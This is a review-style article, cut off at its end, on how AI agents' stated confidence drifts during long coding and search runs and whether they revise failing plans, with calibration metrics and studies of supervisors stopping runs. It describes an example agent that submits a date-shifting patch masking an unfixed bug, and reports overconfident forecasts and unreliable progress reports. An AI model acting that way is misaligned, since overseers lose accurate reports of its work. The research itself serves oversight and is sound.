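# How AI agents' confidence changes over long tasks, and whether they stay willing to revise their plans

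## What an agent's confidence is and how it is measured during a run

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a web search or a terminal command. The software around it, called the harness, carries out the action and returns an observation, such as a page of search results or an error message. This repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of steps. One attempt at a task is a run, which many papers call a trajectory. Before every step, the model reads the history, which is the text of the run so far, including its own earlier reasoning and the observations.

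By step 40 of a long task, most of what an agent reads results from its own earlier choices. Researchers who have measured confidence during a run disagree about whether the agent becomes more or less sure of its first idea. They also disagree about how much measured confidence matters, since an agent can have good reason to doubt its plan and still carry on with it. People who leave agents to work unattended depend on them to stop, ask or change course when the work goes wrong.

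### How an early guess shapes a run

Suppose an agent receives a bug report that an online shop shows some Australian customers a delivery date one day early. The agent opens the file that formats dates and writes that the formatting code must be at fault. It rewrites the function and runs the formatter's own tests, which pass. The shop still shows the wrong day, so the agent writes that an old copy of the page must be in the cache. It clears the cache and, when that changes nothing, adds a line that shifts Australian dates by one day. The date in the bug report is now correct, and the agent submits its fix. The real fault is in a file the agent never opened, which saves times without a time zone.

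Every observation in this run was accurate, but the agent's first guess determined which observations it made, and tests of the formatter cannot reveal a fault in the storage code. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) describes the same pattern in real coding agents, where a wrong diagnosis at the first turn constrains every later patch. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) says that choosing the wrong tool early can "poison" the rest of a run. *When Does an Agent Know It Is Lost?* (Mao, 2026) adds that a confidently wrong action brings back a misleading observation, which can inflate the agent's apparent certainty at the next step. This last claim comes from a thesis proposal, where it is a motive for the research and not yet a finding.

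Zhang and colleagues describe the model as a policy π that turns the history hₜ at step t into an action, aₜ = π(hₜ). The environment then returns an observation oₜ. The run ends with an outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

### Three probabilities under one name

"Confidence" can refer to a fact, a plan or the whole task. After the tests pass in the example, the agent might reasonably put 95% on the claim that the formatter works, 20% on the plan of curing the bug by rewriting it, and 60% on solving the task in the end. These numbers are consistent, because the agent can still look elsewhere:

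P(task succeeds) = P(plan works) + P(plan fails) × P(agent recovers in time, given that the plan fails)

If the agent's current plan has a 0.2 chance of working, and the agent has an even chance of recovering if it fails, the chance of completing the task is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. So a forecast for the whole task already includes an assumption about how ready the agent is to revise its plan.

Most studies of long runs measure the agent's forecast of whether it will complete the whole task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models work on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. After each tool call, they asked the model for the probability that it would succeed within its budget of 70 calls. Other researchers score confidence against whether the current step is correct. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*,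 Hathidara (2026) objects that "the correct step" is poorly defined because a long task usually has many valid routes, and treats the final outcome as the only sound label.

Whether an agent appears overconfident can depend on whether the study measures its confidence in the current step or its forecast for the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measured both at every step on ALFWorld, a simulated household with runs of up to 50 steps. Late in the runs, the models' confidence in the current step was too low, while their forecast for the whole task was too high.

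Multiplying the step confidences does not give the forecast either. In a two-step counterexample from Lin and colleagues, a single coin toss decides both steps. Each step succeeds half the time, and the agent's 50% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated, so the product is 25%. But the run succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never if the first needs heads and the second needs tails.

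### Scoring the numbers

Take n runs, with a confidence cᵢ and an outcome yᵢ for each. Four measures recur in the literature.

- Overconfidence is average confidence minus the success rate: (1/n) Σ cᵢ − (1/n) Σ yᵢ.
- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the runs into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps by bin size: Σₘ (nₘ/n) × |success rateₘ − average confidenceₘ|.
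- The Brier score is the mean squared error, (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)². Lower is better.
- AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.0.

The first two concern calibration, the agreement between confidence and how often the agent is right. AUROC concerns discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures. The Brier score mixes the two. Suppose that three of ten runs succeed:

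| Agent's answer | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% every time | 50 points | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the successes, 70% on the failures | 46 points | 0.52 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 30% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |

The second agent is almost as overconfident as the first, and its ECE is slightly worse. Yet a supervisor who knew how its confidence related to success could stop every run below 80% without losing any successes. The third agent has perfect calibration and the best Brier score, but its confidence doesn't help the supervisor choose which run to stop. Real models' forecasts can also be well calibrated without helping to choose between runs. On ALFWorld, Lin and colleagues found that forecasts from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, ranked runs worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.293. A standard statistical correction reduced the calibration error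 to below 0.001 by making the forecasts nearly constant, but AUROC rose only to 0.498.

AUROC can also mislead, because a predictor can score well just by knowing which tasks are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two tasks from the Django software project, which one agent attempted ten times each. It solved the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate, without looking at the run itself, has an AUROC of 0.90. Of the 100 possible pairs of a success and a failure, it ranks 81 correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. Within-task AUROC avoids this problem by comparing only runs of the same task by the same model. By that measure, monitors that read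 the first few turns of a run reached 0.50 to 0.55, while the paper estimates that stopping runs early becomes worthwhile at roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

Run length causes a similar problem. Hathidara built a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output. In two of three test environments, it matched or beat the stated confidence of an agent specially trained in forecasting. Failing runs tend to be long, so reaching a late step is itself evidence that a run will fail.

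The most useful measure of how confidence changes over a run is probably the signed gap that Lin and colleagues recommend, which is average confidence at step t minus the success rate of the runs that reached step t. A single average over all steps can hide a large error, because too little confidence early and too much late cancel out. The signed gap can also mislead, because the set of runs changes as some finish. On ALFWorld, one model averaged 16 steps and 97% success on the easiest type of task, and 46 steps and 13.5% success on the hardest. By step 45, mostly hard tasks remain, so an agent that answered 50% at every step would look about right at the start and badly overconfident at the end.

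### Ways of reading confidence, and what they miss

Having the model write a number beside each action takes the least compute. Hathidara's agents write an integer from 0 to 100, and the software counts a missing one as 50. If the number stays in the history, the model reads it again before the next step, which could make later answers steadier. A separate query avoids this if the answer is kept out of the history, but it requires an extra call. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked for estimates before, during and after the work.

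Both methods come from research on single questions. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions under suitable prompts. They also developed a form of self-evaluation in which the model sees its own proposed answer and the researcher measures the probability it assigns to the word "True". Neither result covers a model that is 40 steps into a task and building on its own earlier work.

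The confidence a model states can be a crude measure. Goel and colleagues planted wrong intermediate results in chains of arithmetic and asked small open models to state their confidence in a fixed format. The models gave only two values, and were wrong about equally often at each. Wording also matters, and Kaddour and colleagues got the best calibration when they framed the assessment as a search for bugs. A more basic problem, which Barkan and colleagues raise about their own work, is that the reported number may not be the confidence that guides what the model does. They tested this by offering models coding jobs with a reward for success and a penalty for failure, and the stated probabilities strongly predicted which jobs the models accepted. This is good evidence that stated confidence reflects how models decide to take on work, but it doesn't settle whether the same holds for dropping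 a plan halfway through.

Researchers can also measure confidence without asking the agent, by using the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes and averaging these over a step or a run. Many commercial services withhold these probabilities. They also measure certainty about wording, so a model can look unsure because it splits probability between two phrasings of the same command, or look sure while fluently editing the wrong file. Hathidara found that before training, token-level certainty predicted success better than the model's stated confidence did. After training, token-level certainty rose sharply, and in two environments it predicted success worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.399 and 0.430.

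Zhang and colleagues use the whole record of token probabilities. They aim to learn a function F that maps a complete run T, including the log-probability of every token, to a number c between 0 and 1 such that E[y | F(T) = c] ≈ c, where y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. About 70% of the runs that receive 0.7 should therefore succeed. They reduce T to 48 features, which describe how certainty changes between steps, how unstable it is within a step, its level at the first and last steps, and the run's overall shape, including its length. Then they fit a logistic regression to runs with known outcomes. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.656 and an AUROC of 0.614. Their method reduced ECE to 0.031 but raised AUROC only to 0.644, so most of the improvement came from matching the overall failure rate, and little came from better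 identifying which runs would fail. Because the features include the last step, F in this form can score only finished runs and cannot give the agent's confidence partway through.

Researchers can measure confidence by agreement across repeated attempts even when they see only the agent's text. Mao proposes this as a fallback, with five to ten samples. Sampling at every step multiplies the computation a long run needs, and repeating a run that sent an email sends another one. Agreement between actions is also hard to define, because two different database queries may return the same rows. Repeated attempts can also agree on a mistake, as when ten agents all wrongly open the date formatter first.

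The last method uses the model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text. Researchers train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier, on these values. Probes in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predict success before the model starts its answer, and those in *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) classify an agent's activations as success or failure at each time step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) applies probes to the transcripts of failed runs, on the reasoning that a model may encode the failing step even when its output does not identify it when prompted.

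However, a model does not necessarily use the information it encodes. In Goel and colleagues' arithmetic chains, a probe detected the planted error with an AUROC above 0.98, but the same probe was close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues likewise found that probes on the early turns of coding runs only weakly separated good from bad attempts at the same task. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which outside researchers lack for most commercial agents.

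### Confidence and willingness to revise

None of these methods measures whether an agent will change course. For that, researchers have to observe whether the agent changes its plan, opens evidence that could count against the plan, and undoes its own errors. In the date example, when the shop still shows the wrong day after the rewrite, an agent open to revision would look at where the dates come from, whatever confidence level it reported.

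An agent's behaviour can change even when its stated confidence barely does. In Barkan and colleagues' job experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 could solve half of the jobs it was offered. By the fifth offer, it was accepting only about half, the ideal rate, although its stated probability of success had fallen only a little. The researchers attribute the difference to risk aversion.

On ALFWorld, Lin and colleagues could track errors exactly because a built-in planner computes how many steps remain to the goal. At their first error, two small open models had more than 84% confidence in the wrong action. In about six out of ten of these runs, the agent later returned to where it had been before the mistake. Fewer than one in ten went on to succeed, largely because the recovery had used up the budget. The agents could therefore reverse an action they had been highly confident in, but the planner's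 count doesn't show whether they recognised the error or got back by chance.

Confidence drift is a change in an agent's confidence during a run, up or down, that the evidence does not justify. Entrenchment is a decreasing willingness to give up a belief or plan when the evidence goes against it. An agent could show either without the other.

Researchers hold three views of what happens in long runs. The first is that agents grow more certain as they work, including on tasks they will fail. Barkan and colleagues measured this in Claude Sonnet models from 2024 and 2025. The second is that agents lose confidence as a run gets longer and often abandon one line of work for the next. The third is that agents don't act on signs that their plan is failing, although those signs are already in the history or in the model's activations.

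## The view that agents grow more certain as a run goes on

People can become surer of a judgement as they read more, without getting much better at it. In the classic example, Oskamp's *Overconfidence in case-study judgments* (1965), psychologists read a patient's life history in instalments. Their confidence in their diagnoses grew as they read, but their accuracy did not keep pace.

In a 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, Slovic described a similar study of eight expert horse-race handicappers (the passage is reproduced in Big Al's 2020 *Study of Horse Handicappers*). Each expert looked through 88 facts about the horses' past performance and chose the five he would most want to have, then the best 10, 20 and 40. On average, the experts were as accurate with five facts as with 40. Three got worse with more information and two improved, but all eight became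 more confident. When they judged the same race a second time, their rankings also changed more if they had more facts. So people can grow more confident while their choices become less stable, and the same could be true of an agent.

Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, found the same gap between confidence and accuracy in three studies. The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011) gives the figures for one of them, in which college football experts predicted the winners of games without knowing which teams were playing. They started with six statistics per team and got six more in each of four further rounds. Accuracy rose from 63% to 67% and average confidence from 68% to 79%, so overconfidence grew from about 5 points to 12. Tsai and colleagues think that people don't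 allow for how little of the extra information they can use. In a betting experiment in *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), fans who knew the team names earned less money but still believed that the names improved their predictions.

In one large study of human forecasters, accuracy rose along with confidence. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people. In the first month the forecasters were 59.0% confident and 57.0% accurate. In the last month of the third year they were 76.4% confident and 76.1% accurate. The mix of questions had changed by then, but confidence and accuracy also rose together within single questions as the closing date approached. These forecasters had to divide 100% among all the possible outcomes, and they saw their scores whenever questions closed. An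 agent in the middle of a run usually has neither advantage. Still, the result means that rising confidence is a fault only when accuracy doesn't rise with it.

### Forecasts during coding runs

Barkan and colleagues expected their agents, like Moore's forecasters, to predict better as they got to know a task. They used 499 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, dropping one for technical reasons, and tested five Claude models and five OpenAI models, counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as two. When they asked for an estimate after each tool call, they also told the model how many of its 70 calls it had used. Models rarely ran out. After the model submitted its work, they asked it how likely it was that its edits had succeeded.

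All ten models were overconfident, even though the researchers warned them that some tasks might be impossible for them and told them they were being judged on the accuracy of their estimates, not their success on the task. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. o1, GPT-5.1 with reasoning, and the reasoning versions of Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 did no better than the other models, and in some cases did worse. The researchers had expected reasoning training to help because it might encourage a model to correct its course.

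Barkan and colleagues kept every task in the average to the end, so the trend does not come from easy tasks finishing early. If an agent submitted its answer after call 20, its estimate at that point also counted for calls 21 to 70. The success rate was therefore the same at every step, and any rise in average confidence was an equal rise in overconfidence. However, the repeated estimates flatten the later part of the curve, so agents still working after 50 calls may have changed their estimates more than the average shows.

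A well-calibrated agent can become more confident on the tasks it is solving, but its confidence on the others has to fall enough to keep its average confidence constant. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail.

Suppose a model starts with about 70% confidence on every task. By call 10, its average confidence is 90% on the tasks it will solve and 74% on the ones it will fail, so a supervisor could tell them apart fairly well. By call 50, the averages are 93% and 89%. Because estimates for individual tasks vary around these averages, many failures now have higher confidence than many successes. These numbers are invented, but the Sonnet models followed the same pattern. Their AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks successes above failures, improved in the early steps and then fell below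 its starting value, so a late estimate would have been less useful than the first one for deciding which run to stop.

Several Sonnet models recovered much of this ability when they assessed their submitted work, and their AUROC rose significantly. The timing may matter because a model estimating its chances of success during the run can allow for repairs it has yet to make, but after submission it can't make any more. Perhaps the Sonnet models could recognise weak work but overestimated their chances of fixing it. The experiment can't confirm this, because nobody asked the models for both estimates at the same moment.

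By contrast, every OpenAI model except GPT-5.1 with reasoning had a higher AUROC as it worked. These models got better at telling which tasks they would solve, but all except GPT-4o stayed about as overconfident as before.

This is the best evidence for the view that agents grow more certain, but it has limits. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. Their earlier estimates probably stayed in the models' history, which may have influenced the trend. The experiment measured forecasts, not readiness to change course. Other coding agents show the opposite trend. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), average confidence fell from 77% at the middle of a run to 65% at the end, which was still far too high because the agents succeeded only about 31% of the time.

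### Learning from failed jobs

The same Sonnet models became more cautious when they could see that they had failed. In the job experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine short programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for correct code and charging $1 for incorrect code. They drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the tested models could solve and 193 that none could. Each model went through all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable contracts. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

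The models could still see earlier offers, decisions, code and results, and the prompt told them to treat an accepted job that failed as a sign of overconfidence. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its choices, and its profit stayed near zero. The Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the end, mainly by declining more work, since they had become only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do. More capable models did not always learn more, and Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Even after repeated failures, all the models still overestimated their average chance of success, which was 50%.

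Sonnet became more cautious over nine contracts but more confident over 70 tool calls, most likely because each contract ended with a verdict the model could not dispute. In a SWE-bench run, the tests that decide success run only after the agent has submitted. Until then it has only its own tests and its own opinion of its patch. The contracts also had shorter tasks, money at stake and a reminder to learn from failure, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it counts against the strongest form of this view, in which a longer history makes a model more certain whatever the history contains.

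### Debates in which both sides expect to win

It is often hard to say how confident a model should be. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) got around this in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win* by having models compete. Ten models took part in 60 debates on six policy questions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each of its speeches, a model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. It had read the opponent's speeches from earlier rounds but not the one from the current round.

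Each debate has two sides and one winner, so 60 debates give 120 sets of estimates and 60 wins. The average estimate of the chance of winning should therefore be 50%, however the debates are judged. One debater may have good reason to become more confident after a strong round, but across all the debates the rises and falls should cancel out. Instead, the average rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% at the end, which means the two sides' estimated chances added up to about 146% at first and 167% by the end.

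| Set-up | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Two copies of one model, described as equally capable | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Two copies, with the chance of winning given as exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Two copies, each seeing the other's estimates | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended at least 75% confident that they would win, which Prasad and Nguyen call a logical impossibility. That is a little too strong for any one debate. Each side had just written a speech that the other had not read, so each could have had reasons for optimism that the other lacked. This objection doesn't affect the averages, because such reasons can't make more than half of the debaters win.

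The debates between copies are the most telling, because neither side had a reason to rate itself above the other. Confidence rose even among copies that had been told their odds were 50%. Part of the rise in this last case may have corrected estimates that were too low, since a few models started below 50%, with Gemini 2.0 Flash averaging 36%.

The result also may not carry over to agents because debaters must argue for an assigned side, and a model playing an advocate may adopt an advocate's optimism. College debaters are similarly optimistic, putting their chances of winning at about 65% on average in a study that Prasad and Nguyen cite. A coding agent has no opponent and can run a program to find out whether it is wrong. Still, the models' confidence in the debates rose when it should have fallen, over only three rounds and after they had just read arguments against their position.

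### An agent's own text as evidence

One explanation for growing certainty is that language models may learn to treat actions as evidence. They are trained to continue text that mostly records what people did, and those people often knew things that the text leaves out. A programmer who rewrites a date formatter in the training data usually has some reason to suspect it, so a model can learn that an edit to the formatter is a sign of a fault there. If the model then makes the same edit on a guess, it may treat its own edit as evidence that the guess was right.

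*Shaking the foundations* (2021) develops this idea mathematically and calls the mistake a delusion. Let θ be the hidden fact (where the fault is), a the agent's action and o the observation that follows. An agent that treats its action as its own choice, written do(a), should update like this:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

An agent that treats its action as one more piece of evidence includes an extra term:

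P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The extra term, P(a | θ), is how often people took that action when θ was true. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the formatter is at fault. In the training data, programmers edited the formatter in 90% of cases where it was at fault and in 20% of cases where it wasn't. If the agent edits the formatter, the mistaken update raises its belief to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%, before any test result comes back. A second edit, counted as independent evidence, raises it to 95%. The agent has learned nothing about the fault from either edit because, in the paper's words, "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects".

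The effect depends on θ being hidden from the agent. When the agent can observe θ, the two ways of updating lead to the same predictions, according to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022). In a simple formal case in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), the delusion also disappears once the model trains further, on actions that match the information it really has. Developers now train agents heavily on their own runs, so the theory doesn't firmly predict how much of the delusion is left.

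There is direct evidence that models favour an answer because they can see that they gave it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then showed the models advice, supposedly from another model, and asked for a final answer. In half of the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced that answer with "xx". Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the answer was visible and the advice contained no information, the model never changed its answer.

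The first answer gave the model no new information about the city, so seeing it should not have made that answer more probable. Some of the difference comes from chance, because the model's answers vary at random and a model that can't see its first answer may give a different one without reconsidering anything. But Kumaran and colleagues also measured the model's confidence, using the probabilities it assigned to the two options, and found that confidence rose when the model could see its first answer.

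In the same experiment, the models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, relative to advice that agreed, which complicates the view that models simply become stubborn. Kumaran and colleagues found this by comparing each change in confidence with the change that probability theory would require given the adviser's stated accuracy. If the same holds in long runs, an agent's own text would raise its confidence and clear contradictions would lower it too far, so whether confidence rose or fell would depend on how often the agent was contradicted. But the experiment was a two-turn quiz, and a coding agent may have written thousands of words in support of its diagnosis. Planting text in an agent's history is a more direct way to test the effect of those words.

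### Chosen observations and coherent stories

Early choices also determine what an agent sees later, as when the agent in the date example ran tests that could not reveal the real fault. Under probability theory, passing such a test should not change the agent's confidence, because a pass is equally likely whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. If the agent wrongly treats each pass as twice as likely when the diagnosis is right as when it is wrong, the odds double each time. After five passes they reach 32 to 1, and its confidence has risen from 50% to 97% even though every test result was accurate.

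If this is right, the type of tool should matter, and in one experiment it did. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. One had no tools, one was instructed to use a tool, and one was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded successful use of the tool. They compared confidence only on questions that all three versions got wrong, where confidence should ideally be low.

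| Questions and tool | No tool | Instructed to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, web search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA, web search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 mathematics, running code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| MATH-500 mathematics, running code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute the increase to noise in the retrieved text. The agent's choice of queries could have the same effect, because a search for a mistaken answer tends to bring back pages that mention it. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. It also compares versions of a model rather than following confidence through a run. Running code isn't a complete safeguard either, since it tests only what the agent decides to check. Barkan's Sonnet agents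 could run any command and still became more overconfident.

Selection of evidence can't be the whole explanation either. The debaters had no tools and could not avoid their opponents' speeches, yet their confidence rose anyway. Their own cases, however, grew more detailed every round. In his account of the football study for The Health Care Blog, the psychologist Art Markman suggests that a larger body of mixed information gives people more freedom to pick the items that fit the story they already favour. An agent's history gives it the same freedom. By step 40, that history may contain a diagnosis, three patches based on it and an explanation for each test that still fails. These fit together partly because the agent wrote them to, but it may take the fit as confirmation.

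For language models this is mostly conjecture, although one result in the debate study gives it some support. Prasad and Nguyen told some debaters to think through why they would win and also why the opponent could win. Average confidence then rose by only 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%, compared with 10 or 11 points in most of the other debates. The smaller rise fits the idea that confidence grows because models look at only one side of the case, but it would also occur if any mention of losing prompts a model to give a lower number. In another variation, the researchers told models that their opponent, actually a copy of the same model, was highly skilled. The rise shrank to 6.7 points, although the models had no new argument to consider.

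Prasad and Nguyen list other possible causes, including training on human preferences, which tends to make models express high certainty, and training data that contains far more successes than failures. These could explain why a model's confidence starts at 73% instead of 50%, but they less easily explain why it then climbs to 83%. Training data full of successes might contribute to the climb if most long transcripts in it end well, because a model could then learn that long-running work is usually about to succeed. Neither the debate study nor Barkan's tested this, and the lesson would mislead an agent, because its longest runs often fail.

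## The view that confidence falls and plans change often

In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues reported the opposite of Barkan's trend. They had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change about four files on average. Each model's average confidence fell at each checkpoint during the run.

A separate agent, built on the same model as the one doing the work, made these estimates. It could read the code but not change it. Before the run, this assessor saw only the task and the repository. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, it read the run so far and was asked whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion. After the run, an assessor saw the finished patch but not the run that produced it.

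| Model | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | Finished patch | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

The checkpoints are set at fractions of each run, so easy tasks finishing early can't explain the fall. Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's.

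### Doubt that doesn't pick out the failures

These models started far too confident, so some loss of confidence was an improvement. By the last checkpoint, GPT's overconfidence had shrunk from 32 points to 12, and Claude had gone from overconfident to 10 points underconfident. But Kaddour and colleagues call the doubt uninformative because it affected successful and failed runs alike. Throughout, average confidence in runs that would succeed stayed within 5 points of the average in runs that would fail.

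GPT's AUROC stayed at about 0.53, close to chance, and Claude's fell from 0.62 to 0.52. Claude's confidence dropped slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points), so a supervisor who stopped the runs with the steepest falls would have been more likely to stop a successful run than a failed one. "Uninformative" is a little too strong for Gemini, whose AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point. That estimate is imprecise, however, because there were only 22 successes.

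Confidence was high again after the run mainly because the assessor was looking at the patch instead of the record of the run. The record usually includes failed commands and abandoned attempts, while a patch shows only the result. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention to how the code looks and away from how hard the task was. For example, before an attempt to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser, the assessor put the chance of success at 45%. It said the main risk was not knowing exactly what the underlying browser engine calls the setting. An assessor that saw the finished patch found the logic sound and put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed. A patch can look equally tidy with the right or wrong name, so reading it was a poor way to check the name.

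A preference for their own work doesn't explain the high ratings either. In a smaller test of 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points above Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points above its own.

The 17% and 61% figures come from assessors with different material and different instructions, so the jump between them does not mean that Claude regained its confidence. The prompt may also have contributed to the fall during the run, since an assessor asked to look for confusion will probably find more of it in a longer record. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the record.

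Another small experiment found falling confidence where the researchers had predicted a rise. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), models built on their own earlier answers over five turns of conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell from about 87% to 78% on open-ended questions, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed overall. The experiment tested conversations, not agent runs, but its results count against the idea that a model always becomes more confident when it reads its own text.

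### Search agents whose confidence says little until the end

*Last Step Matters* tracked confidence through much longer searches for information. The researchers tested five open-weight models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on 646 questions from BrowseComp, which asks for obscure facts scattered across the web; its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH; and the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The agents could use up to 80 tool calls to search Google and open pages, and each model attempted every question eight times.

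At the end of a run, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. The AUROC was no more than 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 at 90% of the run. Token probabilities did worse, and classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone. If a supervisor stopped every run whose stated confidence was below 80% at the halfway point, about 68% of the stopped runs would be ones that were going to fail, compared with 62% if the supervisor stopped runs at random. At the end of the run, 95% of the runs below the same threshold would be failures, but the rule would miss more than half of all failures.

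Agents' reports of their own progress have a similar weakness. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), the most extreme model tested reported its stage correctly 97.4% of the time once the task was finished, but only 8.2% of the time at checkpoints during the task.

The explanation in *Last Step Matters* is path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. One BrowseComp question asks for a man who was headmaster of a school from the 1940s to the 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. The agent starts by searching for a headmaster who became an ambassador, with 70% confidence, and then rewords the search at 65%. At the third step it leaves out the ambassador clue and looks for a headmaster whose student won a Nobel Prize, at 60%. At the fourth it combines the clues, at 55%, and finds Francis L. Bartels. It opens his Wikipedia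 page at 85%, looks up Nobel laureates from his school at 90%, and confirms the right answer at 95%. The agent's confidence fell over the four searches that led it to the right man.

The researchers counted switches by searching the agents' text for 24 phrase patterns, such as "let me try a different approach". They checked the results against human labels for 200 BrowseComp runs by one of the models, GLM-4.7. Nearly every switch the search found was real, but it found only 76% of the switches people marked, so the true counts are probably higher.

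| Tasks | Runs with at least one switch | Average switches per run |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 86.8% | 8.5 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 69.7% | 4.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 36.9% | 1.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 50.0% | 2.1 |

In the five steps before an agent's last switch, confidence was almost unrelated to whether the final answer was right, with a rank correlation below 0.15 for every model and benchmark. Five steps after the switch, the correlation had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5. Difficulty can't fully explain this rise, although hard questions lead to more switching. When GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs were split by difficulty, AUROC rose in every group, from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones.

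But the steps after the last switch are nearer the end of the run, and confidence becomes informative near the end anyway. A fairer test would compare those steps with equally late steps in runs where the agent didn't switch. A supervisor also can't use this result while the agent is working, because nobody knows which switch is the last until the run is over.

According to the paper's appendix, the main experiment asked agents for the chance that the current step would return relevant information. The 55% in the Bartels example was therefore a forecast for a single search, and there is little reason to expect it to predict the outcome of the run. The researchers also tested two versions of the question that asked whether the current path would lead to the right answer, using one model and two benchmarks, and found the same pattern. But these versions still ask about the current plan, and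 an agent that changes plans eight times can rightly doubt its current one while expecting to finish the task. Some of the weakness of early confidence as a predictor would therefore appear even in a perfectly calibrated agent.

The run history contained better warning signs than the agent's own confidence. A newer model, GLM-5.1, read the first half of GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs and looked for signs such as repeated failed searches. Its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. Some of this advantage may come from recognising hard questions, where failed searches are more common.

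### Whether average confidence really fell

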